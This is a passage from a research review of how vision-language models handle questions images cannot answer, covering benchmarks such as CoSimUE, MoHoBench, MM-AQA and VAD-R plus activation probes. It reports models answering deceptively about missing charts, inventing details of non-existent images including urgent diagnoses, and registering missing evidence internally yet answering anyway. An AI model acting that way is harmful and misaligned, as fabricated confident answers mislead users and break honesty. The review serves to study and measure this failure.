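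That relationship does not hold among the better models. When the seven most accurate are ranked only against each other, the correlation (also calculated here) is −0.68 (Σd² = 94). Among the remaining nine it is −0.58. The correlation across all 16 is positive because of the gap between a stronger group, which averages about 54 on uncertainty, and a weaker one, which averages about 20.

The negative correlations are too fragile to show that accurate models hedge less. Seven models ranked at random would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.68 about one time in nine. The result also depends on which models are included. Adding Qwen-VL, which came eighth, only two points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, changes the correlation from −0.68 to −0.12. Still, a developer who picked a model for its accuracy on visible objects would have learned very little about whether it names the city.

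Hedging could also produce a negative correlation by itself. The accuracy formulas give no credit for a hedged reply such as "there may be a seagull, but I'm not sure." If Claude Sonnet 4.5 hedged on some of the yes-or-no questions, that would have lowered its pair accuracy and raised its uncertainty score.

### What the uncertainty score rewards

The judges see only the answer, without the image or the question, and classify it as a definite statement or an uncertain response. A model that hedged on everything would therefore score close to 100, because hedging is the right response to all 100 questions. The yes-or-no questions are a partial check, since a model that hedged on all of them could not get 85% of the pairs right. But a model may have learned to hedge whenever it reads "which city", and CoSimUE doesn't pair that question with any photograph that shows the answer.

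The prompt also handles the best possible answer poorly. "The picture doesn't show which city this is" is a definite statement, so a judge that followed the instructions literally would give it 0, the same as "Lyon", and would rate "possibly Lyon, or somewhere else in France" much higher. The judges may well have scored flat refusals more sensibly, but the results don't show whether they did. GPT-5's 38.57 could mean that it guessed on most of the questions, or that it declined many of them without hedging.

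The opposite problem may explain MiniGPT4's uncertainty score, which was higher than those of GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL even though the model did barely better than chance on the pairs. The prompt defines an uncertain response as one that "contains ambiguity or lack of clarity", which also describes a rambling or confused answer. It seems more likely that some of MiniGPT4's answers were unclear than that a small model from 2023 was better than GPT-5 at recognising missing evidence.

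Answer length also matters, because a one-word answer has no room for a hedge. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) report that InstructBLIP, whose training data included many short answers, replied only "yes" when asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail. They avoided this in LLaVA-1.5 by adding a request for a single word or phrase to the short-answer training questions, so that the model would give short answers only when asked to. InstructBLIP's 11.28 on CoSimUE may be due as much to this habit as to any failure to detect missing evidence.

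The judges are the six models from 2025, so each also rated its own answers, which could bias the ratings. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had models judge whether programs passed a set of tests, where the correct verdict was known. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, a majority vote of five judges reduced this kind of bias but did not remove it.

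However, this bias can't have changed the CoSimUE scores much. The prompt doesn't tell the judges that sounding uncertain is good, so a judge that favoured its own answers would have no basis for rating them higher or lower. The judges' ratings were also close. Their average standard deviation was largest for GPT-5's answers, at 0.0126 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even if one self-favouring judge caused all of that spread, it would have moved GPT-5's total by only about 0.6 points.

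Agreement this close is a little surprising because the prompt doesn't define the middle of the scale. If the judges rated in steps of 0.1, all six would have given identical ratings to about two in three answers, and a single judge would have been off by one step on the rest. Six judges can also agree and all be wrong, especially when they follow the same ambiguous instruction. *MoHoBench* is better designed in this respect. Its judges separately score whether the model refused, whether its stated reason makes sense and how helpful the response is, and their verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 91.43% of the time.

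With only 100 questions, small differences between scores also mean little. If the questions are a sample of those He and colleagues might have written, the standard error is largest, about 5 points, for scores near 50, and is between 3 and 4 points for scores near 15. The 31-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is much larger than these errors, but the ten-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-1.6 is less certain.

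An opinion about colours is a doubtful example of a hallucination, but the 25 subjective questions have little effect on the ranking of the best models. Without them, the only change in the order of the seven most accurate models is that GLM-4.5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro. On missing information alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.18 out of 50 and GPT-5 scored 18.27.

### The comparisons behind the alignment claim

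He and colleagues compared related versions of the same models to support their conclusions about design. Several of these comparisons involve LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| What changed | Uncertainty score | Co-occurrence pairs (%) | Similarity pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, pretraining only to LoRA | 11.81 → 18.39 | 6.80 → 17.46 | 17.75 → 25.29 |
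| mPLUG-Owl, LoRA to full tuning | 18.39 → 24.12 | 17.46 → 27.22 | 25.29 → 33.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, LoRA to full tuning | 14.82 → 15.63 | 22.15 → 28.85 | 34.21 → 35.63 |
| LLaVA-1.3 7B, new language model and full tuning | 5.29 → 9.11 | 21.85 → 27.69 | 29.76 → 34.42 |
| mPLUG-Owl-v2 to v2.1, new encoder and language model | 13.35 → 24.57 | 32.25 → 38.76 | 33.33 → 47.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B to LLaVA-1.6 7B, higher resolution and new data | 11.83 → 56.65 | 34.91 → 60.95 | 47.70 → 71.84 |

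The mPLUG-Owl series is the main evidence that alignment reduces uncertainty hallucinations. The score doubles from the first version to the last, and the training behind it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *mPLUG-Owl*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2023) first trained the vision encoder and connector on captioned images while keeping the language model frozen. They then tuned the language model with LoRA on about 392,000 instruction-response examples, 242,000 of them text only. The project's code repository, *mPLUG Owl*, also labels the fully tuned version as instruction tuning. So the first step in what He and colleagues call the degree of alignment is the difference between a model without instruction tuning and one with it.

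The pretrained version is also a poor baseline. Ye and colleagues found that without instruction tuning the model understood instructions poorly, and on CoSimUE it got 6.80% of the co-occurrence pairs right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model like that may fail to hedge because it isn't answering the question. Some of the rise from 11.81 to 18.39 could come from learning to answer questions at all, and the rise is small enough to be partly chance.

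It is also unclear whether the improvement had anything to do with questions like the one about the city. The LoRA version earned more than half of its 18.39 points (9.84) on the 25 subjective questions and 6.93 on the 50 questions about missing information. For the other two versions, He and colleagues report only totals, so the gain could have come mostly from the subjective questions.

Going from LoRA to full tuning added 5.73 points for mPLUG-Owl but only 0.81 for LLaVA-1.5. It isn't obvious that full tuning makes a model more aligned, in any sense, than LoRA does. *mPLUG-Owl2* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of tuning LLaVA-1.5 on standard benchmarks and found LoRA slightly ahead, with 79.1 against 78.5 on one set of questions about images and 65.0 against 62.7 on another.

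The co-occurrence results improved more than the uncertainty scores did. In mPLUG-Owl, accuracy on co-occurrence pairs quadrupled over the series while the uncertainty score doubled. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose by 6.70 points and the uncertainty score by 0.81. The comparison is rough because the two measures have different scales, but it fits the paper's conclusion better than its abstract. In the abstract, He and colleagues credit alignment with reducing uncertainty hallucinations. In the conclusion, they credit it with reducing co-occurrence errors but don't repeat the claim about uncertainty, saying only that language models bring "surprisingly limited gains" there.

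The comparison of mPLUG-Owl-v2 with v2.1 makes the abstract's claim even harder to defend. He and colleagues classify it as a change of language model and vision encoder, with no change in alignment, yet the uncertainty score rose by 11.22 points, almost as much as in the entire mPLUG-Owl alignment series. In the LLaVA-1.3 comparison, which they classify as including better alignment, the score rose by only 3.82 points.

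"Alignment" in this part of the paper is close to the cross-modal sense, which has been studied in a more controlled experiment. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how close LLaVA's converted image features come to the language model's representation of a matching caption. The similarity was between 0.03 and 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, so the projector had brought the two hardly any closer than chance. They then retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B with the same data and architecture, but added a loss that pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the others.

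Closer alignment barely changed how often the model reported absent objects. Jing and colleagues used POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Accuracy on randomly chosen objects rose from 87.42% to at most 88.56%. In the co-occurrence case, where the absent objects often appear alongside those in the picture, accuracy fell slightly in all three versions they tried, from 85.13% to around 84.5%. This counts against both the abstract and the conclusion of He and colleagues' paper, at least where alignment means the fit between image features and text.

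The model's use of knowledge did improve. On questions that require facts about people or places in the picture, accuracy rose from 78.39% to about 84% for entities and from 56.79% to about 59% for relations. When asked the city question, a model that can more easily connect a picture with what it knows about the world might recognise more places, but it might also find it easier to come up with a plausible city for a white wall. Jing and colleagues did not ask any unanswerable questions, so their experiment leaves both possibilities open.

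He and colleagues compare InstructBLIP with BLIP-2 in their discussion of visual processing, but the comparison is also evidence about training. InstructBLIP adds instruction tuning to BLIP-2 and changes the module that connects image and text. Its uncertainty score was 2.32 points higher than BLIP-2's, but its accuracy on co-occurrence pairs was 8.29 points lower. The short answers in its training data may have limited the gain.

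The paper's case for Constitutional AI is based on a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest uncertainty score, and its developer used Constitutional AI, but it also differs from the other 15 models in nearly every other way. Developers give all commercial assistants extensive alignment training of some kind, yet the six models from 2025 score anywhere from 38.57 to 70.03, so such training alone evidently does not determine how a model responds to an open question.

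### Model size, resolution and data

The size of the language model has a weak effect at most. Increasing LLaVA-1.6's language model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised the uncertainty score by 3.39 points. Larger language models added 4.28 points in BLIP-2 and 3.11 in InstructBLIP. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, though the score rose in all three cases. *MoHoBench* found a similar result with different questions and with refusal rate as the measure. Across its models, excluding OpenAI's, the correlation between size and refusal rate was 0.46, so size accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

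Swapping the language model for another of the same size had about as much effect. Replacing LLaMA with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, added 2.06 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 1.78 in MiniGPT4. Replacing Vicuna with Mistral in LLaVA-1.6 added 3.69. The LLaMA-to-Vicuna swaps are the closest He and colleagues come to varying only the language model's training, and their effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

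Higher resolution helped with similarity questions but not with open ones. When He and colleagues gave two LLaVA models a higher-resolution encoder, the uncertainty score fell by 1.65 points in one and 0.54 in the other, drops too small to be evidence of harm.

The remaining jump, 44.82 points from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6, is far too large to be chance. According to the project's release notes, LLaVA (2024), the new version takes in four times as many pixels. Its developers also increased the fine-tuning data from 665,000 to 760,000 examples and changed its contents. They added questions about documents and charts, as well as conversations with answers written by GPT-4V, including 15,000 based on requests from real users of the LLaVA demo. The notes do not describe any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

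The new data are the more likely cause, since higher-resolution encoders did not improve the score elsewhere, although the increase in resolution was larger this time. Real users ask questions that a photograph can't answer, and GPT-4V presumably said so in some of its replies, which the model then learned to imitate. The original LLaVA data contained almost no such exchanges. LLaVA gives no count of hedged or declined answers in the new data, so this explanation remains a guess.

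The new data may also have changed the model's tone more than its judgement. In one example from the release notes, a user in San Jose shares a flight's arrival time and asks when to leave for the airport. The largest LLaVA-1.6 model tells the user to leave by 11:00, says the drive takes about 45 to 60 minutes depending on traffic, and adds that leaving earlier is always a good idea. Longer answers in this style contain more qualifications whether or not evidence is missing, and judges who see only the text could mistake the style for awareness of uncertainty.

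LLaVA-1.6 did not improve as much on every test of invented objects. In LLaVA's published figures, the 13-billion-parameter model went from 85.93 on POPE in version 1.5 to 86.23 in version 1.6. On CoSimUE, the same upgrade raised the uncertainty score from 15.63 to 60.03 and more than doubled accuracy on co-occurrence pairs. A habit of saying yes lowers pair accuracy much more than it lowers POPE scores, and LLaVA-1.5 said yes to 84% of CoSimUE's questions, against 65% for LLaVA-1.6. The LLaVA-1.5 figures may contain some error, however. Its reported pair accuracy is 31.16%, but it gave different answers to the two images in only 28.91% of the pairs, and a model can't get a pair right unless its two answers differ.

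The largest effect in the study probably comes from supervised fine-tuning, and none of the comparisons isolates preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to start from one model, change only its training and test it on images it hasn't seen. Suresh and colleagues did this with 10,000 training examples and 900 unanswerable questions.

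## How released models answer questions the image cannot settle

CoSimUE has only 100 open questions. Other researchers have asked released models thousands of unanswerable questions. These models had already gone through whatever alignment training their developers chose. With an ordinary prompt, they rarely decline to answer, though the rate depends heavily on how the researchers picked the questions and worded the prompt.

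### From blind users' photographs to constructed tests

The first collections of unanswerable questions came from people who needed an answer. VizWiz (Gurari and colleagues, 2018) contains photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) credits it with introducing unanswerable questions that arise naturally. A blind person who wants to know a tin's expiry date may photograph the wrong side, and then no model can read the date from the picture.

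HaloQuest (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions written to provoke hallucinations about real photographs and AI-generated images. Blind users' questions show what people really ask, but constructed questions let researchers control what is missing and why. The larger recent tests mostly use constructed questions.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

*MoHoBench* tests 28 models on 12,158 questions of four types about 2,334 images. Of these images, 1,920 are COCO photographs and the rest come from HaloQuest.

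| Type | Questions | Example | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context dependent | 3,122 | Why elephants have gathered by the water | The picture doesn't show the reason |
| False premise | 2,623 | A question about a blizzard in a scene without snow | There is no blizzard |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Whether a scene suggests that all living beings are connected | An opinion, offered as one |
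| Vague description | 2,430 | A question about "the thing" | Which thing? |

Only the context-dependent questions, about a quarter of the total, are like the city photograph. When a question has a false premise, the picture does contain the evidence that shows the error.

The models refused only 21.3% of the questions on average, even though the judge counted indirect refusals, such as a reply that calls the question complex and gives no definite answer. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused most often, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, refused least often, at 7.4%. Phi-3.5-vision has only 4.2 billion parameters and refused 30%, which fits the weak correlation between size and refusal rate.

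A model that refuses often may do so for poor reasons, so its refusal rate alone is weak evidence of whether it noticed what was missing. Llama-3.2-90B got the lowest scores of all 28 models for the reasons behind its refusals and for general helpfulness. The average score for reasons was 6.09 out of 10. In the scoring guide, 4 to 6 is for explanations that are vague, contradictory or at odds with the image.

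Subjective questions lower the average refusal rate. They make up a third of the test, and most models refused fewer than 5% of them. The 5% may instead be a share of each model's refusals, because the chart it comes from shows how those refusals divide among the four question types. For a model with the average refusal rate, a 5% share would mean refusing about 3% of subjective questions, so the conclusion is the same. If models refused 5% of the subjective questions, they must have refused about 29% of the others. The 29% figure is fairer because answering a subjective question with a plain opinion isn't a hallucination.

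The refusal rate is also low because the researchers selected questions that models fail to refuse. Four models wrote nearly 800,000 questions about some 50,000 images. Five strong models then responded to them, and the researchers kept a question only if at least three of the five tried to answer it. Next, o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, checked that the remaining questions fitted their categories. This left just over 80,000 questions, and the final test is a selection from these.

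The five filtering models (o1, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-90B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and QVQ-72B) are also among the 28 in the survey. At most two of them can have refused any question that passed the filter, so their average refusal rate on the answers used for filtering could not exceed 40%, however often they had refused the original questions. If each had refused half of the original questions, independently of the others, they would have refused only 31% of the questions that passed. The filter also lowers the other models' rates, to the extent that they do poorly on the same questions.

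The 21.3% therefore does not estimate how often released models decline in everyday use, where questions include the easy cases that the filtering removed. It is more useful for comparing the 23 models that were not used in the filtering. But half of the 28 models are versions of InternVL2.5, so the average depends heavily on that family.

### Noisy pictures and fewer refusals

A careful observer should decline to answer more often as a picture gets worse. *MoHoBench* tested this with 1,000 of its questions and five models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model received every question once with the original image and once with each of three altered versions. Two versions had random noise added to the pixels, one Poisson and one Gaussian. The third had much lower contrast, with each pixel's distance from the average brightness cut to a fifth.

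Both kinds of noise generally made the models refuse less often, and Gaussian noise had the larger effect. Lower contrast made some models refuse slightly less often and others noticeably more often. The questions were unanswerable even before the images were altered, so a model made a new error each time it answered a question it had previously refused.

The researchers suggest that noise leaves enough of the picture visible to give a false impression of understanding, but they did not test this. Alternatively, some refusals may require good vision. A model can reject a question about a blizzard only if it can see that there is no snow, so noise could reduce refusals of false-premise questions without changing how the model handles missing evidence. The breakdown by question type would help decide between these explanations, but it covers only the contrast test, where refusals fell for subjective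 questions alone.

### Taking the evidence out of answerable questions

Every question in *MoHoBench* is unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate. Madhusudhan and colleagues avoided this problem in MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions, by including answerable questions. They took exam questions on science, engineering and medicine from one existing benchmark and questions about long documents from another, then altered some so that the evidence was no longer enough to answer them.

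They used 22 kinds of alteration. Some remove evidence by masking part of a diagram or hiding the page that contains the answer. Some damage it by blurring the image or changing numbers in a table, and some contradict it with a false caption. Others change only the question, for example by asking about a year the document doesn't cover.

Two vision-language models then checked each altered question. The researchers kept it if both models called it unanswerable, dropped it if both gave a justified answer, and reviewed it by hand if they disagreed. This filter favours questions that models can recognise as unanswerable, which is the opposite effect to the filter in *MoHoBench*. The checking models also came from the same families as the tested models, so if anything the results should overstate how well the tested models perform.

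Even so, the models almost never abstained with an ordinary prompt. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for that prompt, and the second is for a prompt that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published abstention rates for all questions and for unanswerable ones.

| Questions and model | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) |
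|---|---|---|
| Exams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 → 41.7 | 0 → 5 |
| Exams, GPT-5 | 4.9 → 37.2 | 1 → 11 |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 1 → 2 |
| Documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 71.2 | 2 → 9 |
| Documents, GPT-5 | 2.0 → 53.5 | 1 → 7 |
| Documents, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.6 → 37.9 | 1 → 7 |

The warning made the models more selective, not just more reluctant to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 40 percentage points more of the unanswerable exam questions but only about 5 points more of the answerable ones. It could evidently tell many of them apart, but it did not show this under the ordinary prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues told frontier models about penalties on text questions, the models hardly reacted. One possible reason is that a missing page is easier to notice than a mistake in one's own reasoning.

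Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.2% on MM-AQA is surprising because the same model had the highest uncertainty score on CoSimUE, but the tests differ. MM-AQA uses exam questions, asks for an answer with a brief explanation, and counts an abstention only if the reply contains a phrase from a fixed list. CoSimUE gives credit for any hedge. A model can easily hedge about who owns a car and still give a definite answer to something that looks like an exam question.

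The models' confidence ratings distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than their answers alone did. GPT-5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or below as abstentions. This raised its abstention rate on unanswerable document questions from 2.0% to 58.6%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same test questions, so this result is somewhat optimistic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were less useful on the exam questions because it gave high ratings whether or not a question had an answer.

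With the ordinary prompt, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstentions on unanswerable exam questions only from 1.2% to 1.6%. When the prompt told the model to reason first about whether the evidence was available, it abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and still got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. The same prompt reduced accuracy more on documents, where it raised abstentions on unanswerable questions to 82.8% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 67.3% to 46.4%.

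Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer also produced many refusals. With this set-up and the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, but it also declined about half of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. A user would see far fewer uncertainty hallucinations, largely because the system answered fewer questions overall.

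### Which kinds of missing evidence models notice

Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down the results by type of alteration for one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

| Alteration | Declined (%) |
|---|---|
| **Exam questions** | |
| Question rewritten to need unavailable information | 78.5 |
| Several answers made equally defensible | 45.8 |
| Image blurred, darkened or covered by a pattern | 43.3 |
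| Part of the image masked or cropped away | 26.2 |
| **Document questions** | |
| Answer masked or page hidden | 86.4 |
| Numbers or table columns corrupted | 71.4 |
| Question moved outside the period covered | 64.8 |
| Contradictory caption, unit or currency added | 37.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile it when it is degraded or contradictory. The document results mostly fit this. The model usually declines to answer when a page is missing, but usually picks an answer when a caption contradicts a chart.

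The exam results fit this explanation less well. Masking or cropping a diagram also removes evidence, yet it produced the fewest abstentions of all. The researchers propose a better explanation, that models abstain when the gap is obvious. A hidden page is clearly missing, but a diagram with a piece removed still looks like a diagram, so the model tries to work out the answer from what is left.

Models can also guess at exam questions. Lee and colleagues' system scored far above chance on a harder version of the same benchmark without seeing any images, so a model that loses part of a diagram may still be able to give a plausible answer. Each exam category contains only 48 to 80 questions, but the gap between 26.2% and 78.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

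It is hard to tell from these categories how a model would treat the city question. Like the rewritten exam questions, which the model usually declined, it comes with an intact image and asks for something the image doesn't show. But many of the rewritten questions mention things that don't exist or set impossible tasks, while "Which city is this?" is a normal question and a street photograph looks complete. If models decline more often when information is obviously missing, they should do worse on the city question than on the rewritten exam questions.

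### Questions without any image

Asadi and colleagues gave frontier models 200 questions with the images left out, which should make the missing information as obvious as possible. The models usually described an image anyway. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

The details in those replies came from what the models had learned to expect. When asked to identify the tissue on the same non-existent slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each described convincing features. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of non-existent medical image, with a prompt stating that one image was attached. It diagnosed disease much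 more often than it reported normal findings, and some of the conditions it named, such as melanoma and a heart attack, would call for urgent treatment.

The prompt and the product both affected how often this happened. The benchmark-style instruction, which told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, raised the mirage rate. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat applications than when Asadi and colleagues called the same models through the developer interface. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that advantage. Some of the caution users see may therefore come from the software around the model rather than from its training.

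Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of answering without an image. In mirage mode, the model gets the question with no hint that the image is missing. In guess mode, the prompt says that the image has been removed and asks for a best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23, guess mode did better in five, and the two tied in two.

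This is odd, because the best option to pick without an image should be the same in both modes. The researchers infer that when the model behaves as though it has an image, it draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the guess prompt also told the model to rely on its knowledge and write out its reason, and either instruction could have changed the result. But it shows that telling a model the image is missing changes how it answers, even if the model would not have pointed out the missing image by itself.

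Benchmarks give models credit for answering questions about images they haven't seen. Four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when tested on six benchmarks without the images. That range overstates the problem because it includes the points that random guessing would earn. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its score. After subtracting the 20% expected from guessing, it kept 57%.

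Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen a model's habit of describing evidence it never received, because training can reward those descriptions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the experts'.

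### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI has run similar tests on its own models using CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor o3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on partly or wholly impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them.

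This is the clearest sign from a released model that reinforcement learning can teach a model to report missing evidence. It is less clear how well this generalizes. The test closely resembles the training tasks, and a model could pass it by checking whether there is an image, which would not help with the white wall. GPT-5 also improved much less on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable and underspecified questions. It abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

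The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates of deceptive answers for the next two reasoning models:

| Test | GPT-5.1 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing charts, lenient output format | 34.1 | 54 |
| Ordinary user traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of saying that the chart was missing. The rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient, and the strict format made no difference to GPT-5.1. Training therefore seems to have made GPT-5.2 both more likely to answer without a chart and more sensitive to strict format requirements.

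Deception in ordinary traffic fell over the same period, so a developer who looked only at that overall figure would have missed that GPT-5.2 was much worse at admitting that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues likewise found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones.

The vision tests in OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether a model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images, which is a different problem from answering questions the image cannot settle. The GPT-5.4 card does report a related weakness on health questions in text. The model asked for additional context much less often than GPT-5.2, including when important information might be missing.

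### Why surveys can't identify the training step

Released models differ in too many ways for a survey to show why one declines to answer more often than another. Llama-3.2-90B and QVQ-72B are similar in size but have different encoders, language models, training data and alignment training. OpenAI describes a reward aimed at this behaviour in GPT-5's training, but GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI does not report a version of GPT-5 trained without that reward.

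*MoHoBench* comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tests seven sizes of InternVL2.5, each with and without mixed preference optimisation, a form of preference training intended to improve reasoning. However, its discussion of the results doesn't compare the pairs, and training for better reasoning could increase or decrease refusals. *MoHoBench* also trains three smaller models specifically to refuse unanswerable questions, which is a more direct way to find out what each training method does.

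## What models represent internally but do not say

Surveys of released models measure only what the models write. A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to register that evidence is missing, or it may have registered this and answered anyway. If it did register this, it only has to learn to act on that information, rather than learn to recognise missing evidence in the first place. Experiments on models' internal activations suggest that models do register some kinds of missing evidence and answer anyway, but the experiments cover few models, and the internal signal often weakens on new kinds of question.

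### Asking for an answer and asking for a judgement

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, gave 11 models the same questions under two prompts. The direct prompt contained only the photograph and the question. The judgement prompt asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone, and told the model to reply only yes or no.

The questions come from He and Chen's benchmark, VAD-R, which uses unedited photographs. A Qwen model wrote the candidate questions, and 30,386 passed a first quality check. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict answerability from the question alone and kept the 8,357 questions that were hardest to classify. A second Qwen model checked the 4,066 unanswerable ones against the photographs, and only 926 passed. Adding 926 answerable questions gave a total of 1,852, of which 300 form the test set. A human expert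 confirmed 93 of 100 sampled test annotations.

About 44% of the questions ask for a count. The rest ask about positions, text and symbols, or attributes such as colour. In 52% of the unanswerable questions, the relevant part of the picture is too small or lacks detail, and in 44% something hides it (a question can be unanswerable for several reasons). Only 16 of the 926 need information from outside the picture, as the city question does. VAD-R therefore mainly tests whether models detect that the picture doesn't show something clearly enough. In one example, a model gives the number on a distant billboard that is too blurred to read.

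Each pair of numbers in the table below shows the result for the direct prompt, then the judgement prompt. The middle column is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines or judges unanswerable. The last column is the share of answerable questions that the model tries to answer or judges answerable.

| Model | Abstention recall (%) | Recall on answerable questions (%) |
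|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 11.4 → 78.0 | 100.0 → 77.2 |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3 → 94.9 | 98.0 → 68.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.0 → 60.3 | 100.0 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 → 86.0 | 100.0 → 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 → 89.4 | 100.0 → 90.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 → 96.7 | 97.4 → 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 → 98.7 | 96.7 → 38.4 |

The judgement prompt also made models reject questions that were answerable from the picture. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 61.6% of these, so a general tendency to reject questions accounts for much of its 98.7% rejection rate on unanswerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected only 9.9% of the answerable questions and still rejected most of the unanswerable ones.

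The share of unanswerable questions a model rejects minus the share of answerable ones it rejects is a fairer measure of how well it tells them apart. This difference rises from 11.4 points with the direct prompt to 55.2 with the judgement prompt for the open models, and from 14.3 to 63.3 for the closed models. Most of the gap between the two prompts therefore remains after this correction. The gap is especially wide for counting, where Qwen3.6-27B judged 96.8% of the unanswerable questions unanswerable but declined only 12.7% of them when simply asked.

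The judgement scores are probably somewhat inflated, because a question entered the benchmark only if Qwen3.6-27B also labelled it unanswerable. That model is one of the 11 tested, and it labelled which direct replies were abstentions.

### Benchmarks that leak the label

He and Chen filtered the wording because a model can do well on some older benchmarks without comparing the question with the image. They measured this by training classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the model received either the image alone or the question and any answer options without the image.

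In MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, unanswerable questions could be identified from the text alone with 90.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 99.8% on the part made by deleting the correct option. TUBench makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, so whether a question was answerable could be predicted from the image alone 99.7% of the time.

UNK-VQA, which was made by editing existing pictures and questions, leaks much less information about which questions are unanswerable. The text classifier was right 54.0% of the time, which is no better than always guessing "unanswerable", because 54.3% of the questions were unanswerable. Images with a masked object did contain a slight cue.

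On VAD-R, both classifiers were right about 48% of the time, where chance is 50%. A different classifier with more data might still find cues in the wording, because He and Chen had selected the questions using a classifier built on the same model's activations and trained the final check on folds of just 300 questions.

### Reading answerability from activations

At each layer, a vision-language model represents every token as a long vector of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from these vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes:

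p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Training changes only w and b, not the model. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new questions, the activations contain information about it.

He and Chen took h from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. For each layer, they also computed an answerability direction and a score along it:

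d = μ_A − μ_U

z = (h − c) · d / (‖d‖ s)

- μ_A and μ_U are the average activations for answerable and unanswerable training questions.
- c is the midpoint between those averages.
- ‖d‖ is the length of d, and s is the spread of the training scores.

A positive score places a question on the answerable side. He and Chen used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the scores separate the two groups. AUROC requires no cut-off and equals the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

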